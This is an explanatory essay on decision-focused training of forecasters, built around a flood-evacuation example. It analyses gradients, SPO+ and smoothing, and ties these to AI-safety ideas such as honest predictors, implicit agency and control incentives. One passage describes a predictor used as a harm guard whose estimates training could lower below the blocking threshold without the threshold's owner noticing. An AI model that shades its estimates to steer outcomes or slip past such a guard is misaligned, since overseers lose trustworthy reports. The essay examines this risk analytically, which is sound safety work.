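# Does training a forecaster on decision outcomes turn it into a policy?

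## Forecasts, decisions and two ways to train a forecaster

A forecaster is a model that outputs a probability, a distribution or an estimated quantity for something not yet known, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, the load on a power grid at six in the evening or the return on a share. People usually want forecasts to help them make decisions. Grid operators use them to decide when to start generators, and investors use them to decide what to buy or sell. Developers can train a forecaster to match what happens, which is accuracy-only training, or train it so that the actions people choose from its output turn out well, which is decision-aware training.

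In operations research, the study of planning and scheduling, choosing between these two training methods is mostly an engineering decision, and people make it by comparing results. AI safety researchers worry that a model rewarded for good outcomes might come to output whatever produces them. Its forecasts would then be closer to actions than to reports of what it expects.

### Losses, gradients, rules and policies

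JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by a working group of meteorologists, defines a forecast as a prediction of a future state, such as the weather or stock prices. Some forecasts are single values ("12 millimetres of rain") and some are probabilities ("a 30% chance of rain"). Judging a probability forecast takes a long record, because one dry day does not refute a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability it uses.

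A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was, and training searches for a model with a low loss. Under squared error, if the forecast is 0.5 and the day stays dry, which counts as 0, the loss is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. A forecast of 0.4 would have reduced it to 0.16. The model computes its forecast from its inputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient gives the slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Where changing the forecast doesn't change the loss, the slope is zero, so training doesn't move the forecast.

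A decision rule, such as "take an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%", turns a forecast into an action. A policy maps situations to actions. A forecaster combined with a decision rule is therefore a policy, since together they take in weather data and determine whether to carry an umbrella. This is true however developers train the forecaster, so it doesn't by itself settle the dispute, which is about how much the forecaster contributes to that policy and how training on decision outcomes changes its contribution.

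### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three meanings of "good" that meteorologists tended to conflate. Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's actual judgment. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers gain by using the forecast.

Quality is the easiest to measure, although there are several ways to measure accuracy. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) compares two imaginary forecasters. One misses the temperature by 1°F on each of ten days. The other is right on nine days and misses by 10°F on the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of 1°F, but the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, is 1°F for the first and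 about 3.2°F for the second. Brooks and Doswell think most users would get more out of the first. So even a developer who wants only accuracy has to choose a loss, and that choice favours some users' needs over others'.

A forecast can have high quality but little value, or low quality but high value. JWGFVR point out that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right and nearly useless. They also describe a high-resolution model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts each one in the wrong spot. Most standard scores would penalize this forecast, yet a human forecaster writing a public bulletin could find it very useful. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value need not always increase with quality if quality is measured too narrowly. The wind-power industry had the same problem two decades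 later, when *Wind Energy* (2013) described it as unclear how better scores or better calibration benefit the people who use the forecasts, especially when those people use them badly.

Brooks and Doswell call consistency the only kind of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control, but they did not assess it in their study of 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City because they had no access to what the forecasters had privately thought. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) attributes this difficulty to the definition itself, since the judgments in question exist only in the forecaster's mind. Yet nobody can simply ignore consistency, because by Murphy's account it directly affects both quality and value. The problem is worse in one respect for a trained model. A human forecaster who shades a number upward knows the number she started from, but a model may have no separate private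 number. Anyone who accuses it of shading must first say what the unshaded forecast would have been.

### A town beside a river

Most of the argument can be illustrated with a town on a river that sometimes floods. Each day a forecaster gives the probability of a flood, and the town decides whether to evacuate. Evacuating costs 20 units of money, and a flood costs 100 if the residents are at home. For simplicity, we assume that evacuating avoids the flood loss completely.

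| | River floods | River does not flood |
|---|---|---|
| Town evacuates | 20 | 20 |
| Town stays | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of a flood is $p$, staying costs $100p$ on average, and evacuating costs 20 whether or not it floods. Evacuating is therefore cheaper when $p$ is above 0.2, and the two cost the same when $p$ is exactly 0.2.

This is the cost-loss model, and the threshold is always the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces the idea to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. The model is still in use. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses it to evaluate six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses it to evaluate warnings of ice on roads. Its appeal is that one forecast can serve people with very different costs and losses. In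 an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10%, so people whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10% should protect themselves and the rest should not.

The model can also be used to measure Murphy's third kind of goodness. Suppose the river floods on one day in ten. Without a forecast, the town could evacuate every day at a cost of 20 a day, or never evacuate at an average cost of 10 a day, so it would choose never to evacuate. With a perfect forecast, it would evacuate only on flood days, at an average cost of 2 a day. A forecaster can therefore save the town at most 8 a day. Meteorologists use a measure called relative economic value, which is the fraction of this maximum saving that a real forecaster achieves. A forecaster that reduces the average cost to 4 a day saves 6 of the possible 8 and scores 0.75. A negative score means the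 town would have done better to ignore the forecaster and never evacuate.

The rule "evacuate above 0.2" assumes that the forecast is calibrated, and *Early warning of road icing* states it for a perfectly calibrated forecast. If the forecaster habitually doubled every probability, a town that knew this would do better to wait for 0.4. The evaluation in *MW-Nowcast* allows for such cases by trying every available threshold for each ratio of cost to loss and reporting the best result. A user can thus correct for a miscalibrated forecast by moving the threshold. A developer can instead keep the threshold fixed and use decision-aware training, which can distort the forecast until the fixed rule gives good results.

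Meteorologists have occasionally recommended bending forecasts. JWGFVR accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. The advice makes most sense for yes-or-no forecasts, where the forecaster has already chosen a threshold for the user. A town that receives a probability and knows how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm can be cautious by acting at 0.2 instead of 0.5, so it doesn't need an inflated number.

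In this example, the forecast can affect whether people evacuate, but evacuating does not change whether the river floods. The town can therefore check every forecast against the river, whether or not it evacuated. Many real forecasts can affect the outcome they predict, and the argument changes considerably for them. The usual example is a warning of a bank run, which can help cause the run.

### Two losses for one forecaster

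Under accuracy-only training, the developer collects records of past days, each with the rainfall and river levels known that morning and whether a flood followed, and trains the forecaster on a loss such as squared error. Neither the records nor the loss includes the numbers 20 and 100. Under decision-aware training, the developer uses the same records along with the town's decision rule and its table of costs. The loss for each day is what the town would have paid if it had applied its rule to the forecast.

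*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the main technical form of decision-aware training, calls the two approaches prediction-focused and decision-focused learning. The survey usually measures decision loss as regret, the difference between the cost of the chosen action and the cost of the best action given the facts. In the town, staying through a flood has a regret of 80, because evacuating would have cost 20 instead of 100. Evacuating on a dry day has a regret of 20. The cost of the best action does not depend on the forecaster, so training to reduce regret is equivalent to training to reduce cost.

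Now take a day on which the evidence supports a flood probability of 0.3, and compare four forecasts the model might give.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected cost to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.633 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 0.233 | 30 |

The squared error is lowest at 0.30 and rises as the forecast moves away in either direction, so its downward slope always points towards 0.30. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score. The decision loss depends only on which side of 0.2 the forecast falls. Every forecast above 0.2 sends the residents away and gives a loss of 20, so 0.95 does as well as 0.30. A forecast of 0.15 is much closer to the truth than 0.95 is, but it keeps people at home and raises the expected loss by 10.

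In the table, forecasts of 0.95 and 0.30 have the same decision loss. The honest forecast ties for first place on this day, so a developer could fairly reply that the training does no harm. But the training does not protect the honest forecast either, because the loss is the same for every forecast on the correct side of 0.2. This flatness also makes gradient-based training difficult, since the slope is zero everywhere except at a sudden jump. Much of the survey by Mandi and colleagues concerns ways around this problem.

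A forecaster trained on the town's decisions can serve other users badly. Suppose a hospital in the same town would pay 50 to move its patients and lose 100 if a flood caught them there, so its threshold for moving them is a flood probability of 0.5. Given the honest forecast of 0.30, it stays, at an expected cost of 30. Given 0.95, it moves everyone at a cost of 50. The forecaster works well for the town but costs the hospital an extra 20 on average, because its training ignored the hospital's threshold.

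A forecaster with no prediction error has no decision error, as Mandi and colleagues observe, so the choice of training method would not matter if forecasters could be perfect. Real models always make errors, though, and training can minimise them by only one measure at a time. The survey gives the example of a buyer who can take only one of two items, truly worth 2.5 and 3. A model that estimates them at 1 and 9 is very inaccurate but still picks the better item, while a model that estimates them at 2.8 and 2.7 is off by only 0.3 on each and picks the worse one. Decision-focused learning concentrates on reducing the errors that change the choice, which can be just what a business with one recurring decision wants from a limited model.

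### Where an honest number is the safeguard

Some proposals for safe AI need a system whose only job is to output what it believes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want a system that honestly predicts what agents will do and what their actions will lead to, but doesn't issue predictions in order to influence what happens. They worry that training on downstream outcomes gives rise to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Their Scientist AI is a proposal of this kind from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* objects that training today's assistants to please makes them "care" about the effects of their answers, meaning only that those effects in some way influence the output.

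Such a predictor can act as a guard, estimating the probability that an action or answer will cause harm and blocking it if the estimate is too high. As in the town's problem, the decision depends on comparing an estimate with a threshold. If training has lowered the estimate from 0.3 to 0.15, a guard with a threshold of 0.2 won't block the action or answer. The person who set the threshold cannot see that the estimate was lowered, for the same reason that Brooks and Doswell could not check consistency.

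Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem of private judgments by defining honesty in terms of what an output depends on. A predictor is honest in their sense if its prior, model class and data determine its answers, with no influence from preferences about the effects of those answers. It may still be wrong. LawZero's own July 2026 statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

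Training the flood forecaster on old records meets one of Bengio and colleagues' two conditions and fails the other. They want training without any loop in which a model's released outputs, or their effects, shape later training. Decision-aware training on old records has no such loop, because the costs come from a table, the floods happened years ago, and none of the model's forecasts has reached a town. They also want a training objective that measures distance from the honest probability. The town's decision loss fails this condition because it gives forecasts of 0.95 and 0.30 the same score. A developer worried about steering would want to know which of the two conditions protects against it.

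## How decision-aware training works, step by step

What a forecaster can learn from a decision loss depends on how that loss changes the model's parameters, and a single record is enough to show this.

Take a day on which heavy rain fell overnight, the river stood high in the morning and a flood followed. One training step on this record has four parts:

1. The model computes a flood probability, $q$, from the morning's rainfall and river level (its features). Say it outputs 0.10.
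2. An optimization procedure treats $q$ as correct and finds the cheapest action. At 0.10, staying looks cheaper, at an average cost of 10 against 20 for evacuating.
3. The training program looks up what that action would have cost on the day. The river flooded, so staying cost 100.
4. The program calculates how this cost would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Accuracy-only training omits the second and third parts and compares $q$ with the outcome directly. It also takes less computation. Mandi and colleagues point out that decision-focused learning has to solve the optimization problem again for every record on every pass through the data, which is trivial for a choice between two actions but can be impractical for a large scheduling problem.

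In symbols, let $a$ be 1 if the town evacuates and 0 if it stays, and let $y$ be 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a day, and the action that follows from a forecast, are

$$f(a,y) = 20a + 100y(1-a), \qquad a^*(q) = \arg\min_a \; \big[\,20a + 100q(1-a)\,\big].$$

In this notation the decision loss is $f(a^*(q), y)$ and the regret is $f(a^*(q), y) - f(a^*(y), y)$. On this day the decision loss is 100 and the regret is 80.

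The fourth part uses the chain rule of calculus. Writing $\omega$ for the model's parameters, the gradient is a product of three slopes:

$$\frac{dL}{d\omega} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da^*}{dq}\cdot\frac{dq}{d\omega}.$$

The slope $\partial f/\partial a$ is the effect of the action on the cost. Evacuating lowers the cost by 80 on a flood day and raises it by 20 on a dry day. The slope $dq/d\omega$ is the effect of the parameters on the forecast, which every neural network library computes routinely. The difficult slope is $da^*/dq$, the effect of the forecast on the action.

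### Why the gradient vanishes

The town's decision loss is flat because of the slope $da^*/dq$. If $q$ moves from 0.10 to 0.11, the town still stays, so this slope is zero, which makes the whole product zero. At exactly 0.2 the action jumps and the slope does not exist.

The same thing happens in much larger problems. Many planning problems are linear programs, in which the cost is a weighted sum of the decision variables and the constraints are linear too. The best solution always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the region that the constraints allow, so a slightly different forecast nearly always leads to the same solution.

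Suppose again that the evidence supports a flood probability of 0.30, meaning that the river flooded on 30 of every 100 recorded days like this one. A report of 0.10 keeps people at home, while reports of 0.30 and 0.95 both send them away. None of the three receives any gradient, so training does not correct the report of 0.10, even though it leads to the wrong action.

A forecast can still change when its gradient is zero, because the same parameters produce the forecasts for every day. An adjustment that helps on one kind of day shifts the forecasts for others. A forecast of 0.30 could drift to 0.95 this way without raising the decision loss.

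Some decisions vary smoothly with the forecast, so developers can differentiate them directly. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) study a company choosing how much stock to order, whose costs grow quadratically with the amount it over- or under-orders. A slightly higher demand forecast leads to a slightly larger order. For all-or-nothing choices, developers replace the decision or the loss with something smoother.

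### Smoothing the decision

One repair comes from Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*. They let the decision take fractional values and add a quadratic penalty to the optimization problem. In the town, $a$ becomes the share of residents who leave, and the procedure minimizes

$$20a + 100q(1-a) + \gamma\,\big[a^2 + (1-a)^2\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when half the residents leave, so it pulls the decision away from the two extremes.

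At the minimum, the slope of this expression with respect to $a$ is zero, so $20 - 100q - 2\gamma + 4\gamma a = 0$. If $q$ rises slightly, $a$ has to rise by $100/(4\gamma)$ times as much to keep the equation true, and that ratio is the missing slope $da^*/dq$. Problems with many constraints have a system of such equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Wilder et al. and Donti et al. both obtain their gradients by differentiating that system.

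With $\gamma$ set to 10, the solution is $a = 2.5q$ up to a forecast of 0.40, beyond which everyone leaves. On days with a true probability of 0.30, moving the whole town saves 10 on average, so the smoothed loss falls by 25 per unit of $q$ for every report below 0.40. Training now pushes the report of 0.10 upwards, as it should, but it pushes the honest report of 0.30 upwards equally hard and doesn't move the report of 0.95.

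The smoothing causes the push away from the honest report. In the smoothed problem, the town evacuates only three-quarters of the residents at a forecast of 0.30 and all of them at 0.40. Under its real rule, the town already evacuates everyone at 0.30, so raising the forecast to 0.40 gains nothing. On days with a true probability below 0.2, training instead pushes the forecast towards 0.

The result also depends heavily on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ only forecasts between 0.18 and 0.22 have a gradient, so all three reports are stuck again. At $\gamma = 40$ all three have a gradient, which pushes them towards 1. Wilder and colleagues prove that the smoothed decision, judged by the predicted costs, is worse than the best one by at most $\gamma$ times a number measuring the size of the allowed region. In the town that number is 2, so the bound at $\gamma = 10$ is 20, the cost of an evacuation.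 Wilder and colleagues remove the penalty after training, so the deployed system makes all-or-nothing choices, but the penalty helped shape its forecasts.

Other methods smooth by adding random noise to the forecast and averaging the resulting decisions. If the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1, a report of 0.10 leads to evacuation about 16% of the time and a report of 0.30 about 84% of the time, so both have a useful slope. The report of 0.95 is so far above the threshold that its slope is effectively zero. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) finds that performance can suffer when the size of the noise changes relative to the predicted costs. A model can easily cause this change during training, because multiplying every predicted cost by ten leaves the best decision the same but makes the noise ten times smaller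 relative to the costs.

### Replacing the loss: SPO+

The most widely known repair changes the loss and leaves the decision step alone. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) calls regret on problems with linear costs the SPO loss. In its small example, a driver chooses between two roads connecting the same two places, and a model predicts each road's cost as a straight-line function of one feature. Lines fitted by least squares follow the 20 data points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver often takes the wrong road. Lines fitted to the SPO loss fit the data poorly but lead to the right choice every time. Many different pairs of lines do equally well, as long as they cross where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9. The paper attributes the method's success to "better" wrong predictions.

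The loss needs a rule for ties, because at a forecast of exactly 0.2 the town is indifferent between its two actions. If the loss assumed that the town then took whichever action turned out better, a model that forecast 0.2 every day would get a perfect score. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming the worst action in a tie.

To get a usable gradient, they built an upper bound on the SPO loss, called SPO+:

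$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c).$$

Here $c$ is the true cost vector, $\hat c$ the predicted one, $S$ the set of allowed decisions, $w^*(c)$ the best decision under the true costs and $z^*(c)$ the cost of that decision. The derivation starts from an exact expression for regret, which contains a maximum over the decisions that look best under the forecast and a free multiplier on the predicted costs. Three changes to this expression give SPO+. The maximum is taken over all allowed decisions, the multiplier is fixed at 2, and the predicted cost of the truly best decision replaces the lowest predicted cost. None of these changes can lower the value, so SPO+ is never below the regret. SPO+ is also convex in the forecast, so it has no false minimum where training could get stuck.

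In the town, only the extra cost of evacuating instead of staying matters, which is −80 on a flood day and 20 on a dry day. A forecast flood probability of $q$ makes the expected extra cost $20 - 100q$. The SPO+ loss is then $\max(0,\,120-200q)$ on flood days and $\max(0,\,200q-20)$ on dry days. It pushes the forecast up to at least 0.60 on flood days and down to at most 0.10 on dry days, so it reaches zero only when the forecast is on the correct side of the 0.2 threshold by a margin.

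Training goes wrong on days with a true flood probability of 0.30. Each flood day pushes the report up as strongly as each dry day pushes it down, but there are seven dry days for every three flood days. The average SPO+ loss is 30 at a report of 0.10, 46 at 0.30 and 119 at 0.95, so training pulls an accurate report of 0.30 down to 0.10 and leaves it there. The town then stays at home and pays 30 on average, when it could have paid 20.

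This doesn't contradict the theory. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean, such as a bell curve. A flood loss of either 0 or 100 isn't continuous, and at a probability of 0.30 it isn't symmetric either. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) strengthens the result by showing how low the true regret must be when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) notes that squared error has guarantees of the same kind. Developers have to check whether their problem's costs meet the conditions, and in this town squared error would have been the better choice.

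### Learning the loss, and mixing in accuracy

According to *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025), a substitute loss must have nonzero gradients and fall as regret falls. Designing one by hand for each new problem is difficult. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022), Shah, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to pick whichever of two agents, A and B, has the lower cost. When A is the right choice, an obvious substitute is the predicted cost of A minus that of B. This loss has a gradient everywhere, but minimizing it drives the predicted cost of A to minus infinity and that of B to plus infinity.

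Their alternative is to learn the loss. For each training record, they sample forecasts near the true value, calculate the decision loss of each, and fit a simple convex function to the results. One such function is a weighted squared error, with weights that reflect how much errors on that record matter. The function is constructed to have its minimum at the true value, and the optimization problem is no longer used once training starts.

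Suppose the developer samples forecasts evenly between 0 and 1 and fits a weighted squared error to the regret. The weight is about 65 on flood days and 33 on dry days. For a true probability of 0.30, the average learned loss is lowest at about 0.46, so training raises reports of 0.10 and 0.30 and lowers 0.95. The weights depend heavily on the neighbourhood sampled. If the developer sampled only forecasts within less than 0.2 of each outcome, every sample would lead to the right action, both weights would be zero, and the gradient would vanish again. Shah and colleagues assume that the model's predictions end up close to the true values, which is hard to satisfy when the true value is 0 or 1 and the best possible forecast is 0.30.

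Another remedy is to include a measure of accuracy in the objective. Donti and colleagues write that in practice developers typically want a weighted combination of decision loss and likelihood, which measures how probable the forecaster made the actual outcomes. In the town, adding any amount of squared error to the unsmoothed decision loss makes 0.30 the only best report, because 0.30 already ties for the lowest decision loss and alone has the lowest squared error. The smoothed loss from Wilder and colleagues is not lowest at 0.30, so adding squared error reduces the distortion without removing it. If $\lambda$ is the weight on squared error, the best report is $0.30 + 12.5/\lambda$ for any $\lambda$ of 125 or more, so with a weight of 250 the best report is 0.35.

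*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement during training. On a budget-allocation problem, the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss pointed in conflicting directions most of the time, and the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. Because the prediction gradient would dominate a simple sum, the method scales both gradients to the same length and follows the direction halfway between them. In one version, the influence of the prediction loss fades as training goes on, so by the end little in the objective pulls a forecast of 0.95 back to 0.30.

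The table shows which way each loss moves the three reports when the true probability is 0.30.

| Training loss | Report of 0.10 | Report of 0.30 | Report of 0.95 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | up | no change | down | 0.30 |
| Decision loss, unsmoothed | no gradient | no gradient | no gradient | anything above 0.2 |
| Decision loss, quadratic smoothing ($\gamma = 10$) | up | up | no gradient | 0.40 or more |
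| SPO+ | no change | down | down | 0.10 |
| Learned weighted squared error | up | up | down | about 0.46 |
| Unsmoothed decision loss plus squared error | up | no change | down | 0.30 |

Training settles on the honest report only with the two losses that include an ordinary squared error and no smoothing. In the other rows, the distortions differ in direction as well as size, so a user who knew only that a forecaster had decision-aware training could not tell which way to correct its numbers.

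### What the gradient passes through

In every one of these methods, the training signal passes from the recorded cost back through the decision rule, or a substitute for it, to the forecast and then to the parameters. In the standard setting it doesn't pass through the river. If the forecast could influence the flood, and $y$ stood for the chance of one, the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast would have two terms:

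$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da^*}{dq} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{dq}.$$

The term containing $dy/dq$ would reward the forecaster for outputs that make floods less likely. With old records this term is zero, because whether a flood happened was settled years before the model made its forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a fixed list of features paired with costs, and Donti and colleagues draw the features and outcomes from a distribution that the chosen action does not affect.

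Training of this kind can therefore teach a forecaster to report numbers that lead to low-cost actions, but it does not reward numbers for changing the outcome. The two conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for an honest predictor address different terms. Keeping released forecasts and their effects out of training removes the $dy/dq$ term. Only a loss that measures distance from the honest probability addresses the term that runs through the town's decision rule.

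Write $\pi_\omega(x)$ for the policy that the forecaster and the decision rule form together, where $x$ stands for the morning's features. Over $N$ recorded days, the training objective is

$$\min_\omega \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(\pi_\omega(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The forecast enters this expression only through the policy. Donti and colleagues likewise describe their objective as minimizing the real-world cost of the "policy implied by this parameterization". The records give the cost of each action on each day, so a model that never produced a probability could also learn from them. Donti and colleagues compare their method with this approach, which they call model-free policy optimization. They expect it to need more data, because it has to learn the whole mapping from features to actions without a model of demand or the weather.

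Decision-aware training is much easier than most reinforcement learning because the loss from every action is known. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and usually observes only the loss from the action it took. Here, the system doesn't need to try an action to see what happens, and because each record is a single round, there are no later consequences to trace back. Donti and colleagues leave the extension to many rounds for future work.

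The cost of each action is known only because the town's action doesn't affect the river. Suppose the town could also open a floodgate upstream. If it opened the gate and the river stayed low, the record would not show whether the river would have flooded with the gate closed, so the cost of leaving it closed would be unknown. The same condition appears in Mo Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning: When and Why Traditional Prediction Models Fail* (2026), which states that regret can be replaced by the cost of the chosen action only if the true costs are fully observed. The replacement fails if, for example, an adversary sets the costs in response to the decision.

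### When the data arrive in sequence

In the methods above, the developer collects all the records before training starts. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) trains the forecaster while it is in use. In each round, the environment sets the features and a cost function. The decision-maker sees only the features, predicts the costs and acts on the prediction. It then sees the full cost function, including the costs of the actions it didn't take, and updates the model before the next round.

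The gradient is zero here too, so Capitaine and colleagues smooth the decision with a penalty that keeps it away from the boundary of the allowed region. For a choice among a few options, they note that another penalty turns the decision into a softmax, which gives every option some weight and more weight to those with lower costs. In the town, with moderate smoothing, a softmax would give the reports of 0.10 and 0.30 a slope of about 20 and the report of 0.95 a slope of about 0.06, which is far too small to have much effect. Their guarantees also assume that near-ties between actions are rare, because the smoothed decision differs most from the real one near a tie.

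The environment may change from round to round in almost any way, but the method doesn't model how one round's action affects later costs. The update after round ten uses the costs revealed in that round and treats them as given. If the evacuation in round ten changed the river in round eleven, the round-ten update would not account for that effect. The paper's performance measures also ignore such effects, because they compare the forecaster with alternatives on the same sequence of costs, even if the alternatives' actions would have changed those costs.

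Unlike training on old records, online training lets the model's forecasts lead to real actions while it is still learning, and this difference matters for safety. If those actions change the river, the forecaster learns from the effects in the next round's data, whether or not the algorithm has a term for them.

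## Three things "implicit policy" can mean

Donti and colleagues write of the policy that a forecaster's parameters imply, while Bengio and colleagues worry about implicit agency. An engineer could accept the description without sharing the worry, because "implicit policy" can stand for any of three claims:

- Composition: the forecaster and the decision rule together map situations to actions.
- Action-shaping: the forecaster's reports depend on which action they trigger, so a report works as an action.
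- Agency: the forecaster would report differently if its reports had different effects.

### Composition

Mandi and colleagues treat the forecaster and the optimization procedure as one composite model that outputs a decision, with the forecast as only an intermediate step.

This sense is trivial, because any forecast combined with a maximizer is a policy. Even a stopped clock forms one when paired with the rule "eat lunch when the clock shows noon." Decision-aware training therefore cannot be what turns a forecaster into a policy in this sense.

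Conversely, the 0.2 rule can produce any policy, given the right model outputs. For example, if a model outputs 0.95 on Tuesdays and 0.05 on other days, a town that applies the rule will evacuate every Tuesday. Calling the model a forecaster, or having it output numbers that look like probabilities, therefore doesn't limit what the model and rule do together. Any limit comes from how the developer chose the numbers.

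### Action-shaping

A developer can test for action-shaping by keeping the flood records fixed, changing the costs and training again. Under squared error, the reports don't change, because the loss doesn't include the costs. Under SPO+, the substitute loss from Elmachtoub and Grigas, the reports change with the costs. For example, on days with a true flood probability of 0.30, training with SPO+ leads to a report of 0.10 when evacuating costs 20 and 0.20 when it costs 40.

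Sometimes every optimal reporting policy depends on the costs. Suppose the price of evacuating varies from day to day, the forecaster sees the price, and the town always evacuates above 0.2. On a day with a true probability of 0.30, the best report is above 0.2 when evacuating costs 20 and below 0.2 when it costs 40. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this a response incentive, which a variable has if all optimal policies respond to it. If the town instead recalculated its threshold from the day's price, a report of 0.30 would lead to the right action at either price, and the incentive would disappear.

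*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it breaks an initial symmetry by favouring one outcome over another. On this definition, a classifier trained on ordinary log likelihood has no goal, but one trained with an artificial double weight on one class has a preference. In the town example, doubling the weight on flood days moves the best report from 0.30 to about 0.46. The loss learned by Shah and colleagues has almost the same two-to-one weighting, with weights of about 65 and 33.

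A preference of this kind doesn't necessarily destroy information. Someone who knows about the double weight can halve the odds and recover the probability of 0.30. But they can't recover the probability from a report of 0.95 by a forecaster trained on the unsmoothed decision loss, because that loss is the same for every report above 0.2.

### Agency

The standard formal account is *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

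Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. A mouse that has learned these odds goes right. If an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it starts going left.

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues separate a variable from its mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The direction the mouse takes on one trial is a variable, and its habit of going right is a mechanism. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and watches whether others change in response. A variable counts as a decision if two things hold:

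1. Its mechanism responds to the mechanism of some other variable, and still does when that other variable no longer affects anything further. The other variable is then the utility, the thing the agent pursues for its own sake.
2. The response stops when the decision itself no longer affects anything.

This applies to the flood forecaster under decision-aware training with a fixed threshold of 0.2. On days when the true probability is 0.30, training selects a report above 0.2. If the developer raises the cost of evacuating to 40 and trains again, the report drops below 0.2, because staying costs only 30 on average. If the developer also rewrites the program so that the town always stays, the cost of evacuating no longer affects the report. The report is therefore a decision, and the town's cost is its utility.

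This conclusion depends on Kenton and colleagues' assumption that an agent always breaks ties between equally good options using the same order of preference. Without it, a flat loss could let the report change from 0.30 to 0.95 for no reason, which would look like adaptation.

The system that adapts here is the forecaster together with its training process. Once the developer freezes the parameters, the forecaster gives the same numbers whatever the town does with them. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about thermostats and reinforcement learning. They say a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together usually are. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

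On this account, accuracy-only training also produces an agent, with accuracy as its utility, because the agent's reports would change if the developer changed the scoring formula. The two kinds of training differ in what lies between the report and the utility, which a concept from Everitt and colleagues describes.

### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent could gain by using its decision to influence a particular variable. They call this an instrumental control incentive, which an earlier version, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), shortened to "control incentive". There is one on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

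$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d} \mid \text{evidence}\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U \mid \text{evidence}\big].$$

Here $U$ is the utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it, while the optimal decision still determined everything else.

On a day when the true probability is 0.30, a forecaster with decision-aware training reports a probability above 0.2, so the town evacuates at a cost of 20. Let $X$ be the evacuation and $d$ a report of 0.10. If the forecaster had reported $d$, the town would have stayed, at an average cost of 30. Because the two costs differ, there is a control incentive on the evacuation. There is no control incentive on the river, because the report doesn't affect it.

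Under accuracy-only training, the expected squared error for a report of 0.30 is 0.21 whether or not the town evacuates, so there is no control incentive on the evacuation, even though the report causes it. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave out such side effects because the agent gains nothing from them.

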